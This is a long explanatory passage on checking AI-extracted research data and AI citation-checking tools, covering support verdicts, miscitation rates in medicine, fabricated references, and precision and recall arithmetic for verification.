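Extraction errors tend to cluster. In the knee surgery test, the share of fields that both models got right ranged from 60% for one study to 90% for another. The clustering was mild in the polymer check, which found 25 errors in the property names, values and units, spread across 19 of the 120 records. That left 101 records without a mistake, compared with about 97 if the errors had occurred independently at the same rates.

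The share of fully correct rows depends on how the errors are distributed. If the agent copied entire rows from the wrong experiment, the 120 wrong cells could fill just 15 rows, leaving the other 485 (97%) fully correct. If it instead misread the temperature unit in papers that supply 120 rows, each of those rows would have one wrong cell. That would leave 380 rows (76%) fully correct, slightly fewer than with independent errors.

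The second case could do more damage to the research, because nearly a quarter of the temperature column would be wrong even though 97% of the table was right. If those 120 temperatures were all 5 degrees too high, the column's average would be 1.2 degrees too high. Random errors in both directions would partly cancel out. A scientist who cares mainly about temperature therefore needs to know the accuracy of that column, not just of the whole table.

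## How does Citation Checker test a claim against its source?

A provenance entry links a number in a table to the paper it came from, and a citation similarly links a sentence in a manuscript to a paper. But the sentence is usually in the manuscript author's own words, so searching the paper for matching text is not enough. A person or a model has to judge whether the paper supports the sentence.

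### Four questions about a citation

"Citation checking" can mean several tasks, which need different methods:

| Question | How a tool can answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | Search indexes for its title, authors and DOI | A fabricated reference |
| Is it the work the author meant? | Compare the reference with the index record, and the paper's subject with the sentence | The right authors but the wrong paper |
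| Has the publisher retracted it? | Look up its current status | A paper withdrawn for faulty data |
| Does its text support the claim? | Read the paper and compare it with the sentence | A miscitation |

CiteStamp, a free tool for exploring citations, looks up each entry of a reference list in open registries. It tests whether the entry leads to a real work, whether the DOI (the permanent identifier a publisher registers for a paper) belongs to that work, and whether the publisher has since withdrawn the work. ReferenceVerify's *Verify Citations* is a support check, which the service keeps separate from its check of the reference list. Looking up a reference needs only a few lines of data, but a support check needs the text of the paper and a judgement about its meaning.

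A lookup can catch only some cases where the author cites the wrong work. If the title belongs to one paper and the DOI to another, a lookup reveals the mismatch. But if the author picked the wrong paper from their own library, every detail of the reference is correct, and the mistake shows only when someone compares the paper with the sentence that cites it.

A paper's retraction status can change after the author finishes writing, so it's best to repeat this check shortly before submission. A retracted paper in the reference list isn't always an error, because someone writing about research fraud may cite one deliberately.

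According to Abdullahi, Citation Checker tests whether a source supports the claim that cites it. This overlaps with checking whether the source exists, because an agent cannot read a paper that does not exist. But failing to find a paper is only weak evidence that somebody made it up, since many old papers and book chapters are missing from the indexes.

Checking whether a paper supports a claim does not show whether the paper has been retracted, because the text of a retracted paper may still support the claim. To find retractions, a scientist can check whether Citation Checker's SKILL.md file tells the agent to look for them, or use a separate tool on the reference list.

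### From manuscript to verdict

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires the claim, the source's text and a way to compare them. The steps below come from other developers' descriptions of their tools. Citation Checker has to solve the same problems but may use different methods.

Turner's skill accepts a whole manuscript in Word, PDF, LaTeX, Quarto or R Markdown, while ReferenceVerify takes a pasted paragraph and its bibliography. A whole manuscript gives the agent more context. If a sentence reads "This effect was larger in women (12)", the agent may have to go back a page to find out which effect the author means.

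**Pairing claims with references.** Turner's skill first checks that every citation in the text has an entry in the reference list and that the text cites every entry. It also looks for duplicates and for mismatched numbers, names or years. Suppose an author numbers references by hand and inserts a new one at position 5 without updating the text. Every citation numbered 5 or higher then points to the wrong paper, and the agent could check those claims against sources the author didn't intend.

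Turner's skill looks for full text in Europe PMC, arXiv and other open sources, or in a folder of PDFs on the user's computer, which helps because many papers are behind paywalls. *literature-search-europepmc*, an earlier Google DeepMind science skill, searches a database with over 43 million abstracts but only 9 million full-text articles. Citation Checker may use other sources, but any tool that relies on open text will lack the full text of some papers. An open copy may also be a preprint whose numbers changed before publication.

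**Finding the relevant passage.** In a thirty-page paper, only two sentences may bear on the claim. A citation tool from the chip maker NVIDIA turns text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and stores them in a searchable database. It retrieves passages close in meaning to the claim and ranks them again before a language model assesses them. This approach can miss an important limitation that doesn't resemble the claim. For a claim about deaths, the tool would retrieve passages from the results section and might miss a sentence in the methods section saying that the researchers excluded everyone over 70.

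**The verdict.** NVIDIA's tool has four categories, each of which suggests what the author should do:

| Verdict | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The claim agrees fully with the source and its context | None |
| Partially supported | The source supports the core claim, but context or nuance is missing | A small revision may be enough |
| Unsupported | The claim does not match the source, or the source is missing | A major revision, or removal |
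| Uncertain | The information is unclear or insufficient | Further review |

ReferenceVerify's grades are similar: full, partial, unsupported and could not verify. However, tools can use the same grade differently. NVIDIA uses "unsupported" both when the source contradicts the claim and when the source is missing, so an author who deleted every "unsupported" sentence might remove a sound claim because the tool had no copy of the paper. Manusights' *Citation Claim Checker* instead abstains if it cannot identify the paper or obtain its text.

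A verdict is much easier to check if the tool shows the passage behind it. But Miller, in *I built a citation fact checker*, warns that asking for quoted passages can backfire, because a tool may produce a quotation even when the source doesn't contain it. Language models can write a sentence that sounds like the paper as easily as they can copy one.

A script can prevent that error. Nous Research's *Grounded Citations*, a skill for the company's Hermes agent, attaches exact quotations to each source in high-stakes work. It rejects any quotation that does not appear verbatim in the text the agent retrieved, and marks claims from the model's own knowledge as unverified. The quotation check can reject a genuine quotation if the PDF splits a word across two lines. As with excerpts in data extraction, a genuine quotation may still not support the claim.

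### What counts as support?

A source supports a claim if a careful reader of the source would accept the claim as worded, allowing for paraphrase, reasonable rounding and simple arithmetic. For example, a paper that reports 12 deaths among 80 patients supports the claim that 15% died, even if it doesn't give the percentage.

The words "as worded" matter because small changes can make a claim much stronger. Manusights names five things that an author may add without support from the passage: causality, universality, mechanism, a broader population and certainty. If a study found that coffee drinkers in one town had fewer strokes than their neighbours, "Coffee prevents strokes" would turn an association into a cause and apply it to everyone. "Coffee may prevent strokes by relaxing the blood vessels" would be more cautious, but it would add a mechanism that the study did not examine.

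Turner's skill checks for many of the same problems, as well as numbers that differ from the source, misquotations, and findings from a different species or group of patients. This last problem is easy to miss in biology, where a title may name a gene and a disease but not mention that the researchers studied them in mice.

Whether a source supports a claim is also separate from whether the claim is true. Penicillin kills bacteria, but a sentence that cites a paper on knee surgery for that fact should fail the check because the paper is no evidence for it. Conversely, an accurate summary of a badly designed study should pass. Manusights states that its checker cannot determine whether a study's methods are sound, whether the rest of the literature agrees, or whether a claim is universally true.

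Authors also cite papers for reasons other than support. CiteStamp lets users label a citation by purpose, such as supporting a paper, refuting it, extending it or using its method or data. The purpose changes what a checker should test. For "Unlike Chen, we found no effect", it should test whether Chen reported an effect. A tool that searched Chen's paper for evidence of no effect would flag a valid citation.

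### Example: a drug that halved deaths

In this invented example, an author writes: "The drug halved deaths among patients with severe pneumonia (14)." Reference 14 is a trial in which 1,000 patients received the drug and 1,000 received a placebo. The paper reports these results:

| Patients | Deaths with drug | Deaths with placebo | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On ventilators | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
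| Not on ventilators | 70 of 800 (8.8%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 1.17 |
| All | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 0.90 |

The risk ratio is the share of patients who died in the drug group divided by the share who died in the placebo group. A ratio of 0.50 means the drug group had half the risk of death. For all patients, the ratio is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.69 to 1.18. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so even the small overall reduction could be due to chance.

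Reference 14 passes the existence check because its title, authors, journal and DOI all match a real paper. That paper is the trial the author meant to cite, and the publisher has not retracted it. A tool that made only these checks would report no problem.

The support check should fail because the sentence covers all patients with severe pneumonia, but deaths halved only among those on ventilators, who made up a fifth of the trial. A careful reader who had seen the whole table would not accept the sentence.

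The check could still go wrong during retrieval. A search for passages about halving deaths would probably find the ventilator result first, and that genuine passage correctly reports half as many deaths. An agent that read only this passage could approve the claim and show convincing evidence. To catch the error, it has to compare the population in the claim with the population in the passage, then look for the result in all patients.

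Tools might also disagree on the label. Some might grade the sentence as partially supported, because the paper does report half as many deaths in one group, and suggest a small revision. But the correction changes the medical meaning: "Among patients on ventilators, half as many died with the drug as with the placebo, but there was no clear difference across all patients." In this case, the explanation next to the verdict is more useful to the author than the verdict itself.

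The corrected sentence would pass the support check even if the finding were wrong, because the check compares the sentence only with what the researchers reported. The finding might be wrong because researchers who examine many subgroups are likely to find a striking difference in one of them by chance.

### Hard cases

A sentence can contain several claims. If the author had written that the drug "halved deaths, shortened hospital stays and caused no serious side effects (14)", the paper might support only one of the three, and a single verdict would not show which. An agent can split the sentence and check each part, but it also has to check any connection between the parts as a separate claim. For example, a paper might support both halves of "the drug reduced inflammation and therefore saved lives" without showing that one led to the other.

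The reverse problem arises when one claim has several references. For "the drug works in adults and children (8, 9)", one study may cover adults and the other children. Each alone would get a partial verdict, although together they support the whole sentence. In other sentences, the author cites five papers as separate evidence for the same point, and the tool could miss an irrelevant one if it considers them only as a group. A thorough check therefore gives a verdict for each paper and another for the set. For 50 sentences with three references each, this requires 150 comparisons between a sentence and a paper, plus 50 verdicts on the sets.

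A tool that works from text has difficulty with evidence in a figure. For example, a paper may show that patients on a drug lived longer only through the gap between two lines on a graph, with a caption that just names the lines. Manusights abstains if the model cannot return a passage that matches the retrieved text, so it might abstain on such a claim even though a person could easily confirm it from the graph. A model that reads images could examine the graph, but reading values from graphs is also a weak point in data extraction.

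Authors often cite a review article for a result that came from another study. Suppose the invented trial's paper reports that deaths halved among patients on ventilators. A review shortens this to "the drug halved deaths in one trial", and a manuscript cites the review for "the drug halves deaths". A lenient checker might pass the manuscript's claim because it differs only slightly from the review's, but the claim is plainly wrong when compared with the trial.

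*The claim that traveled too far*, a page from the publisher Elsevier, describes a similar process in AI workflows. A claim loses its caveats as it moves from step to step, until it looks better supported than it was at the start, even though no step adds a falsehood. Elsevier advises readers to compare the claim with the passage it is based on and check whether other research agrees. For a result cited through a review, a checker would have to follow the review's reference and read the original study. The better correction is usually to cite that study directly.

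When only the abstract is available, a tool can sometimes confirm a claim but can rarely rule one out. In the pneumonia example, the abstract might give only the overall figures of 9% and 10%. Those figures would be enough to catch the error in the original sentence, but they wouldn't support the corrected sentence about patients on ventilators, even though the full paper does. The tool should then return "could not verify", with a note that it read only the abstract, because "unsupported" would be a false alarm. A "supported" verdict is also less reliable when it is based on the abstract instead of the full paper, because abstracts leave out many of the limitations.

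### A real mistake in Turner's manuscript

Turner manages references with Zotero, a program that stores the details of papers and inserts citations into a document. He adds every entry himself and never copies a citation from plain text, whether an AI or a person wrote it. This prevents fabricated references, but he can still choose the wrong paper from his library or claim more than the evidence supports. He wrote a skill to look for these errors.

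Turner tried Citation Checker on an early draft of an article about moving between academia and industry. In a passage about agreeing with a potential collaborator on contributions and publications, he had meant to cite "Ten Simple Rules for a Successful Collaboration", which Quentin Vicens and Philip Bourne published in 2007. He had instead cited their 2009 article on combining teaching and research. Both articles were in his library and had the same series title.

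The skill reported this as the draft's one major problem. It also found five minor ones, mostly formatting errors in the references and a few claims that went further than their sources. The 2009 article exists, so a check of the bibliography alone would have missed the problem even if every detail of the reference was correct. The skill's author ran this test himself on a single draft, and he does not say how many errors the skill missed. The test is still useful evidence that checking whether a source supports a claim can find a mistake that careful reference management misses.

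Turner's skill covers more of the four questions than Google's tool is described as covering. Besides testing whether a source supports a claim, it looks up each reference's title, author, journal, date and DOI in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and in other indexes such as OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and PubMed. Turner does not list a check for retractions. The skill runs in Claude, ChatGPT and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, while Google made Citation Checker for Antigravity.

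The list of problems comes as a web page, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and is ranked so that an author with little time can start with the most serious. The skill also assesses every reference individually. A list of problems alone would not show whether an unlisted citation passed or the agent failed to read its source.

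## How common are citation errors, and how well does AI catch them?

Mistakes like Turner's are common in published work. In medical papers, about one in six claims that cite a source gets the source wrong, and about one in twelve gets it badly wrong. Human authors have made these errors for decades. Language models also fabricate references, which are easier to detect but have still reached published papers.

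### Miscitation by human authors

The medical figures come from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025). Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies in which researchers compared claims in medical texts with the sources cited for them. The studies covered 32,074 claims and came from 14 countries and 22 medical fields. Baethge and Jergas call each claim a "quotation", even if it does not repeat the source's words.

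| Type of error | Estimated share of claims | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16.9% | 14.1% to 20.0% | 46 |
| Major | 8.0% | 6.4% to 10.0% | 36 |
| Minor | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.5% | 36 |
| Secondary citation | 5.3% | 3.3% to 8.5% | 18 |

The last three rows do not add up to the first because they draw on different sets of studies.

A major error seriously misrepresents the source. One early study found a paper that claimed "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error doesn't undermine the main point. For example, the same study found a paper that referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

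A secondary citation credits a result to a review article or another paper that only repeats it. Many researchers count this as an error, partly because the people who produced the data get no credit. An author who considers the practice acceptable would count somewhat fewer errors.

The claims date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not change significantly over that time. Nearly all of them predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so the results are a baseline for human authors. At the average rates, a paper with 50 such claims would contain about eight errors, four of them major.

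Error rates in individual papers and fields can be far from the average. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study of the same kind could find a rate between 5% and 46%. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, tended to have fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Surgical and non-surgical fields had similar total error rates. The analysis covers only medicine, so the rate in physics or history could be quite different.

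Baethge and Jergas think their total is more likely to be too low than too high, partly because of how they counted. In 22 of the studies, they had to estimate the number of claims from the number of references. They assumed authors cited each reference 1.56 times, the average in studies that gave both numbers. If a study found 20 errors among 100 references, they would divide 20 by 156 and get 12.8% instead of 20%. The studies they adjusted this way averaged 12.7%, while the others averaged 21.5%.

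People don't always agree on what counts as an error. Seven studies measured agreement between raters with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.73, which is good. An AI checker scored against one person's verdicts would therefore be marked wrong on some citations even if it judged as well as a second person.

### Fabricated references

Fabricated references are fairly easy to count, which makes them a convenient measure of hallucination, when a language model produces plausible but false information. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses non-existent citations to study the problem on a large scale. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) examines fabricated citations that got past peer reviewers at leading conferences, and notes that the same risk is difficult to assess from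 a paper's technical statements.

Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found fabricated citations in the final proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The company's chief executive, Edward Tian, said that around half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or relied heavily on AI. An editor who screened only for AI-written text could therefore miss many of the others.

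Publishers told *Nature* that fabricated and inaccurate citations were increasing. An editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. The share of individual references that were fake would be much lower. If every submission had 60 references and each rejected paper had one fake, about 0.4% of all the references would be fake.

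Editors are seeing more fabricated references even as models improve, which can happen if authors use the models more. If models fabricated half as often but authors used them for three times as many references, the number of fakes would rise by 50%. Turner writes that language models "don't fabricate references nearly as much as they used to", and warns that findings about these models usually go out of date within months. The first claim is a researcher's observation, and Turner gives no rate for any current model.

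Tools that look for fabricated references can also reject real ones. The Decoder reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 detected many forgeries but flagged nearly half of all legitimate citations as fake. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, so newer models may do better. CiteAudit, a free web tool built for the task, takes about two seconds to process ten references.

Even a very accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. GPTZero says its tool, which searches the web and academic databases for each cited paper, is more than 99% accurate. Suppose 20 of 10,000 references are fabricated, and a tool correctly classifies 99% of both the fabricated and the genuine references. It would catch about 20 fakes and wrongly flag about 100 real works, so only one flag in six would be right. A person would still have to check the flagged references, but that would be about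 120 instead of 10,000.

### Tests of whether a source supports a claim

The results below come from checkers other than Google's, so they indicate what is possible but do not measure Citation Checker's precision or recall.

In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi describe CiteVerify, a citation checker from FirstPrinciples, which develops AI tools for research. They ran it on 46 physics reports written by the company's AI system. CiteVerify first splits each report into claim-citation pairs. It then searches for the cited works in Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and arXiv, and sets aside any it cannot verify.

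For each remaining pair, a language model compares the claim with the source's abstract. If the abstract is not enough, the tool looks for relevant passages in the full text. It then reports whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or gives insufficient evidence. For an unsupported claim, it can also search for a better source.

The company tested two versions of the report-writing system. In the first, a language model wrote the reference list. In the second, a program assembled the list from a registry of sources.

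| CiteVerify's findings | Model writes the references | Program writes the references |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 725 | 907 |
| Entirely fabricated | 2 | 0 |
| Real works with wrong details | 10 | 2 |
| Pairs of claim and citation | 3,293 | 4,611 |
| Pairs where the source contradicts the claim | 65 | 86 |

Even when the model wrote the references, only about 0.3% of citations were fabricated. Lack of support was far more common. The average share of pairs that CiteVerify judged to be supported ranged from 58.7% to 91.9% across the physics subtopics. Some failures were subtle, such as when a cited paper supported only a narrower statement than the report made, or when the report cited a general background paper as evidence for a prediction about the future.

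These support rates are not directly comparable with the 16.9% error rate in medicine. CiteVerify's "insufficient evidence" can mean that the author made a mistake or that the tool failed to find the right passage. In one particle physics report, the share of supported pairs rose from 50.0% with the first version to 88.9% with the second. The increase may reflect better citations, the tool finding more of the evidence, or both.

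A more basic limitation is that Sadeghi and Khajavi do not compare CiteVerify's verdicts with human judgements, so the counts do not show how many flags were right or how many errors the tool missed. The comparison also uses only one run of each version.

The results do show that checking at this scale is practical. CiteVerify averaged 4.8 seconds per pair with the second version, so a manuscript with 200 pairs would take about 16 minutes. It settled most pairs from the abstract alone, which saves time but makes a "supports" verdict less reliable.

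Researchers need examples with known verdicts to measure a checker's accuracy. *BibAgent* (2026) introduces MisciteBench, a benchmark of 6,350 miscitations from 254 fields. This breadth is valuable because most evidence on miscitation comes from medicine. The paper's own checking system was more accurate on the benchmark than leading language models on their own. A set made up only of miscitations can show what share of them a checker catches, but not how often it wrongly flags correct citations.

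*BibAgent* can also judge a citation indirectly, by looking at how later papers cite the same source. If fifty papers cite a trial for its effect on blood pressure and one cites it for an effect on memory, that one deserves a closer look. This could help when the source is behind a paywall. However, authors sometimes copy each other's mistakes, and the medical error rates suggest that many of those fifty citations could be wrong. If most papers share the same misreading, it could look correct.

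### Recording the evidence during writing

The tools described so far check existing text. Another approach is to record the evidence for each claim as an AI system writes it. In July, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) introduced a Google prototype that does this for AI systems that carry out whole research projects, from reviewing the literature to running experiments and writing the paper. The framework builds a "chain of evidence" as the system works, so that a reader can trace the resulting paper's claims back to the evidence behind them.

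Meng and Pfister designed the framework to eliminate hallucinations, which is a goal rather than a measured result. They also introduced CoE (Chain-of-Evidence) Audit, an automated procedure for evaluating the integrity of AI-generated papers. Google has therefore worked both on preventing unsupported claims during writing and on looking for them afterwards.

Recording evidence early makes claims easier to check. If an agent writes "the alloy melted at 1,340 °C" while it has the source table open, it can store the table's location with the sentence. A checker that receives only the finished manuscript has to find the paper, obtain its text and search for the table. It can fail at any of these steps even if the claim is correct.

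The FirstPrinciples results offer some evidence that prevention works for fabricated references. After a program took over the reference list, CiteVerify found two faulty references among 907, down from 12 among 725. Part of the drop could have come from a change in how CiteVerify matched references, since it relied entirely on web addresses for the second version but not for the first. Prevention is still a plausible explanation, because a program that copies references from a registry doesn't make up titles.

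PaperRaven, a tool by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, also separates these tasks. Torres (2026) explains in *No. 034* that a language model proposes papers for a bibliography, and ordinary code looks up each DOI in OpenAlex and Crossref. The code rejects any paper it cannot confirm, so it might exclude a real book chapter that has no DOI. PaperRaven also records why it included or excluded each paper, so a researcher can review the choices.

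Such lookups do not prevent miscitations. With the registry in place, CiteVerify still classified the source as contradicting the claim in 86 pairs (1.9%), compared with 2.0% when the model wrote the references.

A chain of evidence should help more to keep claims supported, because it links them to their evidence as well as to a bibliography. But it can break after the system finishes writing, for example if a co-author deletes "in mice" from a sentence about a drug. A later check can catch that change, and it also works on manuscripts that people wrote themselves, which have no such chain.

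A model that misunderstands a paper while writing may misunderstand it again while checking and approve its own mistake. A different model or a person is more likely to notice the mistake. The two approaches therefore complement each other, at least for text that an AI system helped to write.

### What Deep Review can show about Citation Checker

Google released another checking tool, Deep Review, in October 2026. Torres (2026) writes in *No. 030* that it checks technical documents for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims, and that researchers get two free reviews a week. Google had tried an earlier version on more than 15,000 conference submissions.

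On a benchmark of 26 papers with 29 known errors in their proofs, the earlier version found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single prompt to Google's Gemini model found 16 (55.2%). This is encouraging for tools that guide a model through a longer procedure. But with only 29 errors, the earlier version's true detection rate on similar papers could plausibly be between about 74% and 96%. Users in the pilot also reported that the system sometimes challenged correct proofs, and the detection rate does not reflect those false alarms.

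In October, Byrnes called Deep Review "impressive, flawed, and historic" in *A review of Google’s AI paper checker*. This assessment from outside Google fits the results of the pilot, in which the system found most of the known errors but also flagged problems in sound work.

These experiences with Deep Review don't show how accurate Citation Checker is, because the tasks differ and a tool could be good at one and poor at the other. A tool may need only the manuscript to find a faulty step in a proof, but it also needs the cited paper to check a citation. A claim is "unsupported" in Deep Review's sense if the manuscript gives no adequate argument for it, and in Citation Checker's sense if the cited paper doesn't back it up.

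Results can also depend heavily on the underlying model. Torres describes a benchmark in which researchers planted 357 errors of four types in real astrophysics and machine learning papers. When they gave the same papers and prompts to three leading language models, detection rates differed by as much as 50 percentage points. Citation Checker's accuracy could similarly vary among the models Antigravity offers.

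### An example with 200 citations

An invented manuscript shows how these rates affect an author. It has 200 citations, of which 20 are wrong and 180 are sound. A checker catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 10% of the sound ones:

- Wrong citations flagged: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- Sound citations flagged: 0.10 × 180 = 18
- Total flags: 16 + 18 = 34
- Wrong citations missed: 20 − 16 = 4

The checker's recall is 80%, but its precision is only 47%, since 16 of its 34 flags are right. There are nine times as many sound citations as wrong ones, so even though the checker wrongly flags only one sound citation in ten, more than half of its flags are false alarms.

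The tool is still useful because the author can find 16 of the 20 errors by looking closely at 34 citations instead of 200. Four of the 166 unflagged citations are wrong, and the author can't tell which, but that error rate is 2.4%, compared with 10% in the whole manuscript.

Precision also depends on how many errors the manuscript contains. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × share wrong) / (recall × share wrong + false alarm rate × share sound)

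The same checker would give these results on three manuscripts of 200 citations:

| Wrong citations | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | 8 | 19 | 30% | 2 |
| 40 (20%) | 32 | 16 | 67% | 8 |
| 60 (30%) | 48 | 14 | 77% | 12 |

The tool's flags are less reliable for a careful author because there are fewer errors to find. A test on manuscripts full of planted errors would overstate its precision in ordinary use. At the average error rate of 16.9% in medical papers, the precision would be about 62%.

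Reducing false alarms would raise precision more than catching more errors would. If the checker flagged only 5% of sound citations, it would raise nine false alarms, and its precision would rise from 47% to 64%. If it instead caught 90% of the errors, it would miss two rather than four, but its precision would rise only to 50%. Which improvement matters more depends on the document. Someone writing a clinical guideline might accept many extra flags to avoid missing one dangerous mistake.

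At the other extreme, a tool that flagged half of all sound citations would raise 90 false alarms. GPT-5.2's rate was close to that in the test for fabricated references. The author would have to check 106 flags, of which only 16 would be right, and might reasonably stop reading them.

Some errors are probably easier to catch than others, but these calculations don't account for that. A checker should easily catch a citation to a paper on the wrong subject, but it may miss a claim that omits one condition from a long methods section. The four missed errors could therefore also be harder for the author to notice.

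One manuscript would also be too small a test of the checker. If it caught 16 of 20 errors, its recall on similar manuscripts could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 400 known errors and the same 80% result, the range would narrow to about 76% to 84%.

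## What should a scientist still check?

A scientist can estimate how many errors are in a particular table or manuscript by comparing part of the output with the sources. They can't work this out from an average accuracy in someone else's test.

### Checking a dataset

Checking starts when the draft schema is tried on a few varied papers. The scientist fills in the table for these papers by hand before looking at the agent's version, because seeing the agent's answers first would make them easier to accept. If a colleague separately does the same and the two people disagree on a cell, a definition in the schema is probably vague.

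Once the full table exists, a script can test every row against written rules. The London session that Macneil summarises found that such checks are often sufficient. It took place on 7 October at a meeting of the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation for sharing research data, with speakers from repositories in fields such as chemistry, crystallography and archaeology.

The repositories use automation to take in data, review it before publication and convert it between formats. They also see a role for AI in quality control and in extracting information from articles or handwritten laboratory notebooks. Some of these uses are running and others are being tested, but the repositories are cautious and still consider human expertise essential.

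Written rules miss plausible errors, so the scientist also has to compare a random sample of cells with the sources. A spreadsheet's random number function should pick the cells, since a person might favour ones that are easy to check. For each cell, the scientist checks the row label, unit and conditions as well as the number.

Suppose 100 random cells contain no errors. If a share p of all the cells were wrong, the chance of drawing such a clean sample would be:

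(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For p = 3%, this is about 4.8%, and it is lower for higher error rates. The scientist can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. For any clean sample, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cells, so 300 clean cells would put the error rate below about 1%.

Even 3% of a large table is a lot of cells, and the limit rises quickly if the sample contains errors:

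| Errors in 100 random cells | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong cells in a table of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | About 120 |
| 1 | 4.7% | About 190 |
| 3 | 7.6% | About 300 |
| 5 | 10.2% | About 410 |

The calculation assumes that the scientist draws each cell separately. Checking whole rows may be easier, because a row's values may all be on one page of the paper, but it reveals less when errors are concentrated in a few rows. If the agent copied 15 of 500 rows entirely from the wrong experiments, a random sample of 13 rows with eight cells each (104 cells) would miss all the bad rows about two times in three. Checking one cell from each of 100 random rows would miss them less than one time in twenty.

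A sample spread over eight columns also provides little information about any one of them. Each column gets only 12 or 13 cells, and finding no errors in 12 cells doesn't rule out an error rate of 20%. If the scientist's conclusion depends on melting temperatures, they should draw 100 cells from that column.

An error in the sample can help the scientist find others. For example, if the agent overlooked a note about units, the scientist should check every value from that paper and from papers with the same layout. After correcting any errors, they need to draw a new sample, because the old one came from the uncorrected table.

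The scientist should check extreme values separately, because a random sample will usually miss a handful of them. If a column has temperatures near 60, sorting it will bring a value of 331 to the top, where it is obvious that the agent left it in kelvin. An extreme value may also be real, and possibly the most interesting result in the table, so the scientist should go back to the paper before deleting it. Values that repeat suspiciously often are also worth checking. If half the papers seem to report a pH of exactly 7.0, the agent may have filled blanks with a guess.

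None of these checks finds measurements that the agent left out. To find those, the scientist has to read some papers in full and list every relevant value before looking at the table. If they find 200 values in ten papers and the table has 190 of them, the agent's recall on those papers is 95%.

To look for missed papers, they can search a different index, or follow the reference lists of the papers they have. The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how many papers exist:

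estimated total = (papers in search 1 × papers in search 2) / papers in both

Suppose Paper Finder returns 160 relevant papers and the scientist's own search returns 100, with 80 in both. The estimated total is 160 × 100 / 80, or 200. The two searches together have found 180, so about 20 are still missing. The formula assumes that a paper found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both searches tend to find the well-known papers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

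### Checking citations

With a manuscript, the scientist should first confirm that the tool gave a verdict on every citation, and find out whether it read each cited paper in full or only the abstract. Then, for each flagged citation, they should open the paper and read the text around the passage the tool relied on, since the passage alone may leave out a condition, such as the group of patients it describes. They should do this before accepting any suggested rewording, because if the flag was a false alarm, the new sentence could be less accurate than the old one.

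The tool will miss some errors. In the invented manuscript with 200 citations, the checker flagged 34 and missed four errors among the other 166. If the author reads the sources for a random 40 of those 166, the sample has about a one in three chance of containing none of the four. Even if all 40 are correct, as many as ten of the 166 could plausibly be wrong.

A random sample is therefore good for discovering that a checker has missed many errors, but poor at finding the last few. To find those, authors should choose which citations to check by how much harm an error would do. A wrong source for a drug dose, for example, could do far more harm than one for a background remark. Authors should read the source for every claim that the paper's argument depends on, whatever the checker's verdict. They should also prioritize claims about causes, exact numbers, and claims that the checker approved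 from an abstract.

### Why a second pass by the same model is weak evidence

Asking the model to check its own work is much quicker than checking by hand, and it catches some slips, such as a skipped row, because the model may not skip the same row twice. It is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because the model will probably repeat it, and the second pass will then seem to confirm the first.

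Suppose the first reader gets 120 cells in a table wrong. A second reader who is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the first reader's, would also get about four of those cells wrong. If the second reader repeated half of the first reader's mistakes, 60 wrong cells would pass both readings.

Even models from different companies share many errors. In the 2026 knee surgery test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did not give a fully correct answer in 56 of 384 fields. Gemini 3 Pro also did not in 45 of those 56. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, they would have overlapped in about eight fields.

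The test was small, and its strict grading may explain part of the overlap in errors. Some fields are also hard to find in the papers. The cause matters little to a scientist who uses one model to check another, because the second model fails mostly where the first did. Two passes by the same model probably share even more errors.

Disagreements between models are still worth following up, but the random sample should include cells on which the models agree.

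### How carefully do people check?

People can also accept AI output too readily, especially after dozens of correct answers in a row. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

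Scientists may have checked some of the other two-thirds in ways the chat doesn't show, such as opening the original paper to confirm a number, and some requests need no checking. The study, which comes from OpenAI, measures how often scientists question the output, not how many errors they miss.

A research group can measure how well it catches errors by planting some. One person changes ten values in a copy of the table, and a colleague checks the copy without knowing which ones. If the colleague finds eight, they are catching roughly 80% of errors. Finding no errors in 100 cells would then put the error rate below about 3.7% instead of 3%, because the unrounded 3% limit is divided by 0.8 to account for missed errors.

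### Paywalls and licences

A scientist whose library subscribes to a journal can often download a paywalled paper and give the PDF to the agent, but permission to read a paper doesn't always include permission to process it with software. Library contracts with publishers differ on whether users may download papers in bulk or upload them to an outside AI service, so it's best to ask a librarian before processing several hundred papers. Open papers also have licence conditions, and some forbid commercial use.

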